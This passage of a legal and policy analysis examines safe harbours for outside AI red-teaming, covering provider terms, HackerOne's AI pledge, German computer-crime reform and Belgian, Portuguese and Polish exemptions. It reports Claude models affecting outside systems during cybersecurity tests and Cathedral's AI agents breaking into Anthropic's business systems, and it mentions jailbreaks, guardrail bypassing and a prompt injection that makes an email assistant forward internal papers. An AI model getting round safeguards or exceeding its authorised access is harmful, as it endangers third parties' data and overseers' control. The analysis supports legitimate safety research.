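Plenty of AI testing goes ahead anyway. Longpre and colleagues themselves list dozens of published studies that found weaknesses in released models. The list leaves out studies that people abandoned, but it shows that fear has not stopped the field. The 38% of security researchers who had given up a target is a plausible guide to the scale of the problem, but the share of AI evaluators could be well above or below that. Evaluators depend more on a single company's goodwill, but fewer of their tests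 come close to a hacking offence. A survey of evaluators could reuse the 2017 questionnaire and list account loss alongside legal action, cost and lack of access. The results would show whether evaluators need protection from lawsuits as much as they need a promise that their accounts will stay open.

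## AI providers' terms, access programmes and safe harbour pledges

AI providers could settle much of this uncertainty themselves, because they write the terms and decide which accounts to close. Longpre and colleagues compared the published policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere, Inflection and Midjourney before asking providers for protection in 2024. Some of these companies already promised not to sue people who reported flaws, but the promises mostly covered traditional security problems, such as a way into someone else's account. A researcher who got a chatbot to produce hate speech had broken the usage policy and could not rely on these promises.

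Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so a researcher could follow every rule and still lose protection after publishing something the company disliked. Only Google and Inflection gave users any explanation of how they enforced their policies, and Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. OpenAI responded to an early draft of their paper by extending its safe harbour pledge to "academic model safety research", but they still found it unclear which tests this covered.

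### What providers and researchers would promise

Under the proposed legal safe harbour, a provider would not take or threaten legal action against a good-faith researcher who followed its disclosure rules. It would treat her tests as authorised under American hacking law, waive copyright claims against her for bypassing technical protections, and suspend its terms of service as far as the research required. If someone else sued her, the provider would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

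Under the technical safe harbour, the provider would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts and would reinstate any it had closed by mistake. It would also offer an appeal and have outsiders review applications for research access. It could not restrict a study on the grounds that the results might hurt the company.

In return, researchers would test only the systems the provider had listed, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would not deliberately open other people's data. If a flaw exposed such data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies, which is close to what data protection law already requires.

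For Longpre and colleagues, the most important condition is that the company should not be the only judge of good faith. Protection would depend on what researchers did, not on who they were, so an artist or a journalist could qualify as easily as a professor. Researchers would have to be able to justify their conduct in court afterwards.

A court is too slow to help a researcher whose account is closed during a study, so the proposal would also let trusted universities or non-profit organisations approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would receive its own API keys (the codes that identify a customer's programs) and would be responsible for any misuse of them. The University of Michigan has already acted as a similar intermediary for research on Meta's social media data.

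This arrangement has practical problems. OpenAI's business agreement prohibits customers from transferring API keys to third parties, so OpenAI might have to change that agreement first. A university that is responsible for misuse may also reject riskier projects. And the keys give access to the API, whereas the chatbot team wants to test the product that patients use.

### Flaws that several models share

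In a 2025 follow-up paper, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre, Appel and 32 co-authors explain that many researchers never report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer even though similar systems often have the same flaw.

The paper proposes a standard report form. The researcher names the system, records when she tested it, describes how to reproduce the flaw and identifies the policy that the output violates. If the flaw lies in the model's answers, she should also say how often it appears. The chatbot team could easily fill in the form because it already counts dangerous answers, but someone with only one shocking screenshot could not.

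A new coordination centre would pass each report to the companies affected. Government emergency teams already do something similar in web security, and did so for the owners of the compromised servers in Fiebig's scan. The task is harder for AI because companies don't always disclose which models they build into their products, so a researcher may not know whom to warn. A report that reaches some companies before they can fix the flaw may also help an attacker.

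Longpre, Appel and 32 co-authors also drafted legal language for providers to adopt. They say a provider should not take legal action unless there is evidence that the researcher broke the provider's rules of engagement. This is slightly more generous than the 2024 proposal, which expects researchers to be able to justify their actions. They also want providers to accept anonymous reports and to pay for reports of safety flaws as well as security flaws.

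In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

### The terms at OpenAI and Anthropic

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. The table compares this policy and Anthropic's October 2025 consumer terms for the United Kingdom with OpenAI's European consumer terms and its business agreement.

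| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Automated queries | Consumers may not extract data or output automatically; businesses may extract data only as the service permits | Consumers may not use bots or scripts without an API key or explicit permission |
| Bypassing safeguards | Prohibited for consumers and businesses | Prohibited without prior authorisation |
| Reverse engineering | Prohibited; the consumer terms make an exception where the law does not allow such a ban | Prohibited, with the same exception |
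| Routes for outside researchers | Promise covering academic model safety research (2024), red-team network, researcher access programme | Prior authorisation, disclosure policy for security flaws |
| After a suspension | Appeal to the company | Appeal to the company; the UK terms also confirm the right to sue over a wrongful suspension |

Other providers have also made exceptions for people with permission. Google's general terms of May 2024 prohibited jailbreaking, meaning attempts to get around a model's restrictions through prompts, except within the company's own testing programmes. xAI's January 2025 usage policy exempted official red-team members and anyone else with the company's permission.

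Anthropic bans intentionally bypassing guardrails, including by instructing the model to produce harmful outputs. The team does not do this when it asks its ordinary questions, and running into a block is not in itself a violation of the policy. Rewording a question after a refusal is more likely to need authorisation.

The policy's exception for security research lets people use Claude to test computer systems that they own or have permission to test, but it does not allow them to test Claude itself.

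The rule on multiple accounts prohibits using them to avoid detection, get around guardrails or send inputs that would break the policy anyway. A researcher who openly uses two of her own accounts to check whether one can read the other's conversations does none of these things, unless the check involves bypassing a guardrail. The policy also expressly prohibits returning under a new account after a ban.

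Anthropic's UK consumer terms include a much broader clause, which prohibits conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to detriment of any type, "including reputational harms". Read literally, this could cover a study whose results embarrass the company. In Germany, that reading would face the same objections as bans on publishing test results, and a judge would probably prefer a narrower one. But a researcher who isn't a lawyer may still read the clause literally.

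Anthropic does not promise in its usage policy to keep researchers' accounts open. If it suspects that a user may have violated the policy, it can warn her, slow the service down, or suspend or end her access. Red-teaming researchers can easily raise that suspicion, because some of their prompts look like violations.

### HackerOne's standard pledge

Since January 2026, companies have been able to adopt HackerOne's Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor instead of writing their own pledge. It is a counterpart to the statement on ordinary security research that HackerOne has offered since 2022 (HackerOne, 2026). HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* (Johnson, 2026) that existing American guidance on security research did not necessarily apply to all AI research.

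A company that adopts the safe harbour pledge treats good-faith AI research as authorised and agrees not to take legal action over it. The company also grants a limited exemption from any terms of service that would restrict the research, and supports the researcher if a third party makes a claim over authorised work. The pledge covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls.

Under HackerOne's guidance, covered research includes probing a model's behaviour, unintended outputs, safety bypasses and robustness. That would include both kinds of prompt in the chatbot study. Its definition of good faith also requires the tester to access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, and to use the results primarily to promote safety or security. "Solely" should not be read too strictly, since a doctoral student also tests to earn her degree.

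HackerOne rejects the sole discretion that Meta and Anthropic had claimed to decide whether a test was in good faith. It says the researcher and the company whose system was tested should try to agree on this, and should look to common practice in security research if they cannot. It also says that a company may not withdraw the protection retroactively, and that the protection should not depend on whether the researcher had accepted certain terms before she began.

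However, adopting the pledge does not change which systems a company has opened for testing. If a provider lists its API but not its consumer chatbot, the pledge does not cover the team's study of the chatbot. The pledge is also a legal safe harbour rather than a technical one, since HackerOne's description of the commitments does not mention account suspensions.

It is hard to tell how many companies have adopted HackerOne's AI statement. Adopters display a badge on their own programme pages. HackerOne applies its older statement to every new programme by default, but companies have to opt in to the AI statement. The January announcement mentions Anthropic and Lufthansa as customers, but it doesn't identify any company as an adopter of the AI statement.

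### What a pledge is worth in Germany

HackerOne warns that its statement may not suit every company's circumstances. Under German criminal law it should work fairly well, because a public authorisation is a standing invitation and so counts as consent under section 202a. The consent must exist when the researcher carries out the test, so a pledge published in June does not cover a test done in May. The company can withdraw its consent for future tests, but not retroactively for tests it had authorised.

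The good-faith condition is more troublesome, because a prosecutor could argue that a tester with mixed motives never had consent. On the prevailing view in German trespass law, a shoplifter who enters an open shop during business hours does not trespass, because the owner admits everyone who behaves like a customer, whatever they secretly intend. By analogy, a tester who visibly keeps to the published rules has consent even if she hopes to make her name with the results. The analogy is imperfect because the pledge more or less makes good faith an explicit condition of access, which shops don't usually do.

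Under German civil law, a company cannot normally give up a claim just by announcing it, because section 397 of the Civil Code requires a contract. But a published pledge can be an offer. Under section 151, a researcher can accept it without replying if the company does not expect a reply, for instance by starting her tests in reliance on the pledge. A dated copy would help her prove what the pledge said. Even if a court found no contract, a company that invited tests and then sued over them would probably violate the general duty of good faith in section 242.

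The wording of a pledge matters because section 276(3) of the German Civil Code does not allow anyone to release another person in advance from liability for intentional wrongdoing. A tester who gets around a guardrail breaks the terms on purpose, so a bare promise to overlook future breaches might not protect her. Permission avoids this problem, because conduct that the contract allows is not a breach. HackerOne's pledge combines a promise not to sue with an authorisation and an exemption from the terms, so it suits German law better than a simple waiver would.

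A pledge for Germany should also mention criminal complaints, because "legal action" does not obviously include a request for prosecution. The injured party normally has three months to make that request after learning of the act and who committed it (section 77b of the Criminal Code). This period starts when a researcher reports a flaw under her own name.

If a test exposed another customer's conversation, that customer could still claim damages under the GDPR, whatever the provider had promised. The provider would then at least confirm that it had authorised the research, which would be useful evidence. HackerOne does not say in its description that the provider would also pay the researcher's lawyer.

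If California law governs the account contract, a judge would probably assess the civil side of the pledge under that law too. A German criminal court would still apply German criminal law to a researcher working in Germany.

### Suspensions and threats

Most of the suspensions that Longpre and colleagues knew of remain undocumented because the affected researchers wanted to stay anonymous. Midjourney suspended more accounts than the other three companies and also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open a new account. OpenAI was often lax about enforcing its policy, but many researchers still hesitated to test its models.

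Some companies used their terms to discourage research into copyright. Midjourney warned users that if they knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You". Under Meta's licence for Llama 2, a model anyone could download, users lost the right to use their copy if they relied on the model's outputs in an intellectual property lawsuit.

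The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement after prompting ChatGPT to show that it could reproduce the newspaper's articles. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss parts of the case and alleged that the newspaper had hacked its product. OpenAI was defending itself, not suing a safety researcher, but the allegation shows how a provider may describe unwelcome testing when money is at stake.

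In September 2024, the technology site Ars Technica reported that OpenAI had emailed users who tried to make its o1 model reveal its hidden reasoning, warning them that they could lose access if they continued. One recipient, Marco Figueroa, managed bug bounty programmes for AI at Mozilla.

These incidents do not show a campaign against researchers, and no AI provider appears to have sued an independent safety tester. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) object to implicit threats of bans, which deter research even if the company never carries them out. A provider that never intends to enforce its terms against researchers would lose little by putting that in writing.

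### Cathedral and Anthropic

On 26 October 2026, the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. The dispute that followed is partly about whether Anthropic had invited the test. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the test took place under Anthropic's authorised vulnerability disclosure programme, but Anthropic says that Cathedral did not fully follow the rules.

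The agents got in through business software from other companies. They reached meeting transcripts, salary details and internal messages about Anthropic's models, according to Cathedral's draft report. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that these included business contact details and some basic user account records. Anthropic said the agents had not reached customers' conversations or the models themselves.

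凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Washington Post's account, reports that the AI startup Cathedral said it had broken into Anthropic's internal systems within 12 hours. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of failing to disclose everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, in line with good security research practice. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the newspaper's request and thought the researchers had found a significant problem.

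A finding can be important even if the people who made it broke the rules. German courts would treat these as separate questions, as they did with the programmer in the Modern Solution case.

A clause giving Anthropic sole discretion over good faith would let one party decide the dispute. HackerOne's standard would refer both sides to common practice, but it doesn't specify who could rule on what that practice requires. The accusation about undisclosed activity, by contrast, is a question of fact that a complete log might have settled quickly. Cathedral could have deposited such a log with a third party during the test.

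Anthropic can consent to someone reading its own salary records, wherever it stores them, but not on behalf of a software supplier or that supplier's other customers. Although attackers would be unlikely to respect such a limit, HackerOne restricts protection to systems that the adopter owns or controls, so the part of the test that goes through other companies' software would probably be unprotected.

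Cathedral also had a commercial interest, since it sells AI security tools. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, reports that investors valued it at $1.4 billion within months of its founding. Most professional security researchers have commercial interests too, and these do not rule out good faith. But they give the company being tested an easy way to dispute a tester's motives, which is a reason to base a safe harbour on conduct that others can check.

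None of this closely resembles the chatbot study. Cathedral's agents broke into business systems, while the team would use its own account to question a public product. A provider that cited the incident to justify prohibiting all unapproved testing would be confusing two very different risks.

### Invited testers

Providers often answer requests for more openness by pointing to the outsiders they already work with. OpenAI chooses members of its red-team network from applicants, commissions the work and assigns it. Johnson reports that some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers can apply separately for access to study safety and misuse. Anthropic has let METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, work inside the company.

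Such testers, unlike ordinary customers, may examine a model before its release or with some of its safeguards switched off. An outsider cannot be sure that the model she tests on Friday is the one she tested on Monday, which makes her measurements less reliable. Invited access is better for studying a model's underlying abilities.

It also depends on the company's continuing consent. After Claude models affected outside systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026, Anthropic temporarily stopped external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models. According to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, they later resumed with new requirements for the outside organisations. The pause was a sensible response to real accidents, but a company could use the same power to stop an evaluation that was going badly for it, and the public would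 have trouble telling which reason lay behind a pause.

Invited and independent testing also differ over publication. In its disclosure policy for security flaws, Anthropic asks researchers to notify it before revealing a flaw, and states that it fully supports their right to publish. Requiring notice is reasonable for a server vulnerability, but makes less sense for a finding that one medical answer in fifty is dangerous, because patients can use that information immediately, while the company may need months to correct the problem.

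### Why providers want to choose

Providers' main worry about safe harbour pledges is that abusers will pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that a pledge based on conduct protects nobody who breaks the law or the disclosure rules, so it would not help a criminal in court. They argue that the present terms mostly discourage honest people from looking for flaws that abusers exploit anyway.

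The answer is convincing for lawsuits, because a court can examine the conduct afterwards. It is less convincing for blocking accounts, because a provider has to decide whether to block someone while she is still sending prompts. Closing the account a month later does not take back dangerous instructions she has already received. Longpre and colleagues therefore combine the promise with advance review or an independent appeal.

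Anthropic's own programmes suggest that providers can sort users to some extent. People who need Claude for security or life sciences work can apply for verification and, once verified, use it with adjusted safeguards. This would not work for the chatbot team's study, because changing the safeguards would change what the team wants to measure. The team needs the provider to promise that it will keep the account open and leave every filter in place.

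An abuser who obtained such a promise by posing as a researcher would face the same filters as everyone else but could keep trying for longer. That risk is small for questions about the dose of a common medicine but serious for questions about weapons, because a filter that blocks 99 attempts may let the hundredth through. A provider therefore has good reason to insist on knowing who the tester is before allowing tests that involve weapons.

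## European laws and drafts that exempt security research from punishment

A provider's pledge covers only that provider's systems, and the provider can withdraw it for future tests. An exemption in criminal law would apply to every provider. Belgium, Portugal and Poland have enacted exemptions for security research, and the German Justice Ministry drafted one in 2024.

### A third paragraph for section 202a

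Section 202a punishes only unauthorised access. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Strafgesetzbuches*, which appeared in early November 2024, would therefore define when a researcher's access is not unauthorised. Under the proposed section 202a(3), the researcher must intend to find a security gap, defined as a vulnerability or other security risk of an IT system. She must also intend to report the gap to the people responsible for the system, the service provider that runs it, the maker of the application or the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). Her act must also be necessary to find the gap.

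The exemption covers academics, commercial testers and hobbyists, because the ministry thought all of them make systems safer. Researchers need no prior sign that a system is faulty, and they keep the exemption even if they find nothing. They do not have to use a particular reporting channel, but they do not qualify if they plan only to publish the flaw on their own website.

The draft requires an intention to report, but no actual report. The ministry wanted it to be clear at the time of the act whether it was a crime, which would be impossible if the exemption depended on a later report. As a result, a researcher who meant to report a flaw but then sold the data instead would not be guilty of the hacking offence. The ministry expected courts to believe such a claim only rarely, since what people do afterwards is evidence of what they intended. It added that trade secrets law or section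 42 of the Federal Data Protection Act would usually still apply, and it accepted a gap for data that are neither secret nor personal.

The ministry decided against keeping the act an offence and giving researchers a justification to raise later, because employees would then have to commit the offence and hope that a court accepted the justification. Many could not do that without breaking their employer's compliance rules or the conditions of a research grant.

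The same exemption would cover intercepting data (section 202b) and altering data (section 303a), since security researchers can hardly avoid altering some data. It would not cover computer sabotage (section 303b). The ministry left the offence of preparing such acts (section 202c) unchanged, arguing that someone who prepares exempt research is not preparing a crime.

The draft would also raise the penalty for especially serious cases under sections 202a and 202b to between three months and five years in prison. These include cases where the offender causes a very large financial loss, acts commercially or impairs critical infrastructure. A professional tester who copied far more data than necessary would lose the exemption and might then face this higher penalty because she tests for a living.

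The ministry had little evidence that courts were convicting researchers. In 2022 the police recorded 13,206 cases of spying on data and related offences, but courts convicted 43 people under section 202a. Media reports suggest that fewer than ten proceedings involved security research. The ministry therefore based its case for reform on the argument that the law deterred researchers, an effect that conviction figures cannot measure.

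### When a researcher must ask first

An act is necessary only if no milder means would work equally well, and the ministry's example of a milder means is asking the affected party for permission. A strict reading could undo much of the exemption, because any researcher can email a request before a test. But the ministry also writes that it can be desirable to look for flaws without first getting consent from everyone who might be entitled to give it.

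The two statements are consistent if courts read "equally well" strictly. A request works equally well only if the researcher is likely to get an answer in reasonable time and the answer does not spoil the test. In the study by Gamero-Garrido and colleagues, more than half of the companies never replied, so a court would have good reason to doubt that an email would get an answer. The argument is even stronger for a server-side scan of thousands of sites, but a researcher who wants to test a single company's system has a harder time explaining why she did not ask.

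The necessity requirement also means that a researcher remains punishable if she opens more data than she needs to establish the flaw. For example, if one record is enough to prove that a database is open, the exemption does not cover opening a second.

### Objections to the draft

Trade associations mostly supported the proposal. The Gesellschaft für Informatik (2024), the German Informatics Society, expressly welcomed the exemption. *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf des Bundesministeriums der Justiz* (2024), by the internet industry association eco, praised the clear conditions but asked for an explicit reference to the exemption in section 202c. The ministry considered this legally unnecessary. eco replied that most of the people who have to follow the provision are not lawyers, which is a good reason to add the reference.

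*Modernisierung des Computerstrafrechts* (2025), published in the lobbying register by the digital industry association Bitkom, calls for clear definitions, requirements for passing on information, and precise rules to protect trade secrets and copyright. The draft deals with trade secrets and copyright only in its explanatory notes, which do not bind courts. There, the Bundesministerium der Justiz writes that research meeting the conditions of section 202a(3) would normally count as a legitimate interest under section 5 of the Trade Secrets Act, provided that the researcher keeps the secret adequately protected. It adds that EU law leaves Germany no room to create a copyright exception for security research.

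In *The new cybercriminal law*, Dennis-Kenji Kipker, a professor of IT security law in Bremen, points out that the draft does not explain how researchers should prove their good intentions, which real offenders may also claim to have. He advises researchers to document what they do and why. He also explains that the ministry could not simply refer to the BSI's guidelines on reporting flaws, because the constitution requires parliament to define crimes itself. Such a reference would let somebody else change the limits of the offence without parliament noticing.

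The most interesting objection for AI testing comes from ADAC, Germany's largest motoring club. Its *Überarbeitung des Computerstrafrechts* (2024) argues that the exemption is too narrow, because people who investigate data protection violations would still risk prosecution. For example, an engineer might bypass a car's access security to prove that the car secretly sends its maker a record of every journey. She has not necessarily found a vulnerability, since the system may be working as designed. She might call the transmission a security risk, but the draft does not make clear whether a court would agree. ADAC wants a wider exemption that covers her, and sent the ministry a further statement in March 2026.

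### No new bill by December 2026

The governing coalition collapsed the week the draft appeared. The associations still sent their comments that December, but the government never adopted the draft as a bill, and parliament did not vote on it.

The next coalition, of the CDU, CSU and SPD, promised "legal certainty for IT security research" in its coalition agreement, as heise online's *Hacker Paragraph* reports. In late August 2026, *Raus aus der Grauzone* called the promise no more than a vague declaration of intent. No new draft appears to have followed by early December 2026.

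The ministry has support for reforming the law. The president of the BSI has called for researchers to be safe from prosecution, and a Green member of parliament backed her. Carmakers also want the reform because they have to test the software that many suppliers provide for their products. Elektroniknet's *»White Hat Hacking«*, a July 2026 commentary by Kirsten Matheus of the carmakers' association VDA, called for work on the law to resume quickly. AUMOVIO's *Hackerparagraph reformieren und Rechtssicherheit für Cybersecuritytests schaffen* (2025), a register entry by a car parts supplier, calls for intent to determine whether a test is a crime.

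Parliament did pass a different cybersecurity law on 12 November 2026, according to *Bundestag beschließt Cybersicherheitsgesetz* (2026). The Bundesregierung's *Mehr Sicherheit im Internet* describes it as extending the powers of the BSI, the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police. A researcher who scans or probes without consent should therefore assume that section 202a still applies as it has stood since 2007.

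### Should the law require intent to harm?

The Informatics Society welcomed the ministry's approach in 2024, but in its August 2026 white paper, Petersen and colleagues instead propose making intent to harm an element of sections 202a and 202b. They say this would shift the burden of proof to the manufacturer and relieve people who report a flaw properly.

That description is not quite accurate, because neither the manufacturer nor the accused has to prove anything in a German criminal trial. The court must acquit unless it is convinced of every element of the offence. This would also be true under the ministry's draft, because acting without authorisation is an element of section 202a. If a judge could not rule out that a researcher meant to find and report a flaw, and her act was necessary, the judge would have to acquit her. In practice, though, Kipker is right that she would need some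 evidence, since the ministry warned that merely claiming good intentions would not be enough.

The two proposals differ most over people who want neither to help nor to harm. The ministry expressly refused to exempt someone who breaks into a system just to see whether she can. The Informatics Society's proposal would exempt her, but it might also exempt much less sympathetic people. The administrator who sold the health ministry's emails wanted €600 a disc, and it is doubtful that he meant to harm anyone. A jealous husband who reads his wife's messages may only want to know the truth. Parliament could cover the administrator by also punishing people who intend to make money, as section 42 of the Federal Data Protection Act does, but that would not cover the husband.

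Directive 2013/40/EU may be another obstacle because it generally requires member states to punish intentional access "without right", even if the person means no harm. The ministry's draft fits the directive more easily because it changes what counts as "without right".

Prosecutors could open an investigation under either proposal, because they need only sufficient factual indications of an offence, and a researcher's own report shows that she gained access. The Informatics Society's version would help her somewhat more at this stage, because a polite report contains no sign of an intent to harm. But a hostile company can allege one, as Modern Solution did against the programmer, and that accusation would probably have been enough to start an investigation even if the law had required intent to harm. Under the ministry's draft, a report through the company's official channel would be strong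 evidence of good intent and might persuade a prosecutor to close the case early. Neither proposal rules out a search of the researcher's home before then.

Petersen and colleagues also want parliament to set standards for access security, so that poor protection no longer counts as access security, and to legalise the tools that researchers need. They advise against making researchers register, because registration would delay urgent reports and criminals could register to look trustworthy. These are fair objections to a register of people who report flaws. They apply less to Hantke and colleagues' suggestion that an independent body review planned scans, because someone who finds a flaw by accident has no scan to register.

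### Belgium, Portugal and Poland

Petersen and colleagues count seven European states that expressly allow ethical hacking and two more that drop prosecution under certain conditions, but note that one of their sources is partly out of date. Elsewhere, researchers depend on prosecutors' discretion. According to heise online's *Bundestag report*, which summarises a comparison by the German parliament's research service, Dutch prosecutors consider it important that ethical hackers can keep searching for and reporting flaws. In Lithuania and Sweden, as in Germany, hackers who act without the operator's consent generally commit an offence.

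Belgium's exemption is in Article 23 of its 2024 law implementing NIS 2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive. The researcher must act without fraudulent intent or intent to harm and do only what is necessary and proportionate. She must send a short notice to the organisation and the national cybersecurity centre within 24 hours of discovering a possible vulnerability, and a full report within 72 hours. She may not publish the vulnerability without the centre's consent. She needs a written agreement before testing some sensitive public bodies, such as the intelligence services.

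Portugal's Decree-Law 125/2025 added Article 8-A to its cybercrime law. The article exempts illegal access and illegal interception from punishment if the researcher's only aim is to find vulnerabilities she did not create and to improve security by disclosing them. It bans certain methods, including overload attacks, phishing, password theft and malware, and any economic gain beyond ordinary professional pay. A researcher can therefore receive a university salary and still be exempt, which resolves in Portugal the kind of concern German researchers have about section 42 of the Federal Data Protection Act.

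Poland exempts security researchers who enter a system, but the exemption is narrow. Petersen and colleagues call Polish law the most liberal of the three and cite Article 269b §1a of the criminal code, which exempts people who act solely to secure a system. That paragraph concerns hacking tools and passwords, much like section 202c in Germany. The exemption for entering a system is in Article 269c and has more conditions. The researcher must notify the operator immediately, cause no damage and harm no public or private interest. Article 269c also does not mention Article 267 §1, the Polish offence closest to section 202a, which punishes anyone who gets at information by breaking or bypassing its protection. A German parliament that copied Article 269c would therefore leave out the case it most needs to cover.

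The table compares these laws with the German draft. The Polish column describes Article 269c.

| | German draft | Belgium | Portugal | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can rely on it | Anyone | Anyone who follows the national reporting procedure | Anyone | Anyone |
| Purpose | To find a flaw and report it | No intent to defraud or harm | Solely to find flaws and improve security by disclosing them | Solely to secure a system or develop a way to do so |
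| Limits on method | Only what is necessary; no sabotage | Only what is necessary and proportionate | Only what is necessary and proportionate; list of banned methods | No damage and no harm to public or private interests |
| Reporting duty | Intention to report is enough | Notice within 24 hours, full report within 72 | Immediate report to the owner, the national authority and those responsible for any personal data obtained | Immediate notice to the operator |
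| Payment | No rule | No express ban, but demanding money may suggest fraud | Only ordinary professional pay | No rule |
| Treatment of data | No more access than necessary | No more access than necessary; no publication of the flaw without consent | Confidential; deletion within ten days of the fix; no breach of data protection law | No specific rule |
| Bars civil claims | No | Mostly not; some protection for passing a report to the centre | No | No |

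None of these laws gives researchers general protection from lawsuits. This lack of protection matters much more to a tester who has accepted an AI provider's terms of service than to someone who scans websites.

Each exemption also applies only under its own country's law. A researcher who works in Germany cannot rely on the Belgian exemption before a German court, even if the server is in Brussels. If she meets the German draft's conditions but reports after four days, she might still be liable in Belgium. A scan of 20,000 sites could involve dozens of such laws, so she would be safest following the shortest deadline and the longest list of banned methods.

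### Austria and the United Kingdom

Austria's special intent requirement spares most honest researchers from punishment under section 118a of its criminal code. The section punishes a person who overcomes a security measure only if she wants to learn personal data that others have a legitimate interest in keeping secret, or to put someone at a disadvantage by using the data or the system.

Yet security researchers in Austria do not feel safe. Netzpolitischer Abend AT's *77. Netzpolitischer Abend am 22.10.2026* (2026), the announcement of a discussion in the Vienna parliament, warns that people who report flaws responsibly still risk criminal proceedings. During a debate in January 2026, a speaker for the liberal NEOS party reminded the Nationalrat (2026), Austria's lower house, that a health ministry under Green leadership had once filed a complaint against the digital rights group epicenter.works.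 A complaint is easy to file even if a conviction is unlikely, which is a reason to doubt that the Informatics Society's proposal would end the fear of investigations in Germany.

The same debate concerned a resolution asking the government to examine how the law could better protect researchers. According to one speech in the Nationalrat (2026), the resolution seeks practical guidelines based on a careful review of criminal and data protection law. Support for the resolution did not mean support for a broad exemption. Another speaker in the Nationalrat (2026) rejected any blanket immunity and wanted researchers to be required to inform those affected immediately and not to publish. By October the reform of section 118a was still under discussion.

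British law is stricter on paper. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 punishes knowingly unauthorised access to a program or data, even if the person does not overcome any security. The Act has no defence for research in the public interest. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defence for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, as long as they meet certain safeguards, but he did not present a legal text. The usefulness of such a defence will depend largely on whether researchers have to prove it themselves, which the German draft does not require.

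### Which AI flaws are vulnerabilities?

Legislators wrote these exemptions for software that lets intruders in. The German draft covers a *Schwachstelle* (vulnerability) or another *Sicherheitsrisiko* (security risk) of an IT system. The Bundesministerium der Justiz took this wording from a planned version of the law on the BSI, which is about keeping information available, intact and confidential. In that context, bad medical advice from a chatbot is not an IT security risk. A defence lawyer could still argue from everyday German, where *Sicherheit* means both security against attackers and safety from accidents, so a chatbot that recommends a fatal dose is a *Sicherheitsrisiko*.

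The European definition is a little broader. NIS 2 defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw in a digital product or service that a cyber threat can exploit. Under the EU's Cybersecurity Act, a cyber threat includes any event or action that could adversely affect a system's users or other people, as well as the system itself. Courts in Belgium and Portugal would probably start from these definitions, because both countries introduced their exemptions with laws implementing NIS 2.

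Leaks are the easiest flaws to classify because they affect confidentiality. A chatbot that reveals another customer's conversation has a vulnerability under any of these definitions, as does an email assistant that forwards internal papers when a stranger's message contains instructions to do so. If an agent deletes a customer's records by mistake, without an attacker, the flaw still causes data loss and should at least count as another security risk under the German draft.

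A guardrail that users can get around is a less certain case. It is a protective measure, and someone can deliberately exploit its weakness to obtain instructions for a crime. That possible harm to other people may be enough under the European definition, but it may not be under the narrower German reading, because the information was never confidential.

Harmful advice in reply to an ordinary question fits this wording badly. When a patient asks about a medicine and gets a wrong answer, nobody has exploited anything. The words "potential event" leave some room to argue otherwise, but a court that accepted that argument would turn nearly every product defect into a cybersecurity matter. Bias fits even less well. A chatbot that gives women worse advice than men has a serious fault, but no data is leaked and no system fails.

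This gap is smaller in criminal law than it looks. A researcher needs an exemption only for conduct that would otherwise be an offence, and asking a chatbot questions through one's own account is normally not an offence under section 202a. Tests that reach stored, protected data come closest to that offence, and they usually reveal a vulnerability in the ordinary sense.

The difficult case is a researcher who bypasses real access security to prove a fault that may not be a security gap. For example, she might want to read a provider's protected instructions because she suspects they tell the chatbot to recommend an advertiser's medicines. If she is right, the system is doing what its owner wants, and there may be no security gap to report. This is the ADAC's objection applied to AI. A legal safe harbour that included such tests would need separate wording, such as "a flaw that could harm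 users or other people". It would also need stricter limits on access, because almost any curiosity about a company's internal files could fit such a broad purpose.

### Reporting a flaw that nobody can fix quickly

The German draft's list of recipients works reasonably well for AI. A hospital that offers patients a chatbot is responsible for the system, and the developer of the underlying model could count as the maker of the application. The recipients are joined by "or", so the researcher needs to plan a report to only one of them. The BSI is useful when she cannot tell whose model she has tested, but it has no special knowledge of drug doses or discrimination. She could also send her findings to a health authority, though that report alone would not meet the draft's requirement.

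The deadlines in the enacted laws cause more trouble. Security researchers can often tell when they have found a flaw, for example when a server first returns a stranger's file. The chatbot team may see its first dangerous answer within an hour, but it will not know whether that answer is a rare accident until doctors have rated thousands more. If a Belgian court treated the first answer as a possible vulnerability, the team would have to report it within 24 hours. The report would alert the provider to the study, and the provider could change the chatbot before the team had finished measuring it.

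Fixing a flaw in an AI model is also less clear-cut than fixing one in software, where a patch can often close the hole completely. Petersen and colleagues give 45 to 90 days as the usual time for correcting a software flaw before publication, and longer for hardware. A provider that retrains its model may reduce dangerous answers from one in fifty to one in two hundred but make some other kind of answer worse, and neither the provider nor the researcher can easily say whether that counts as a fix.

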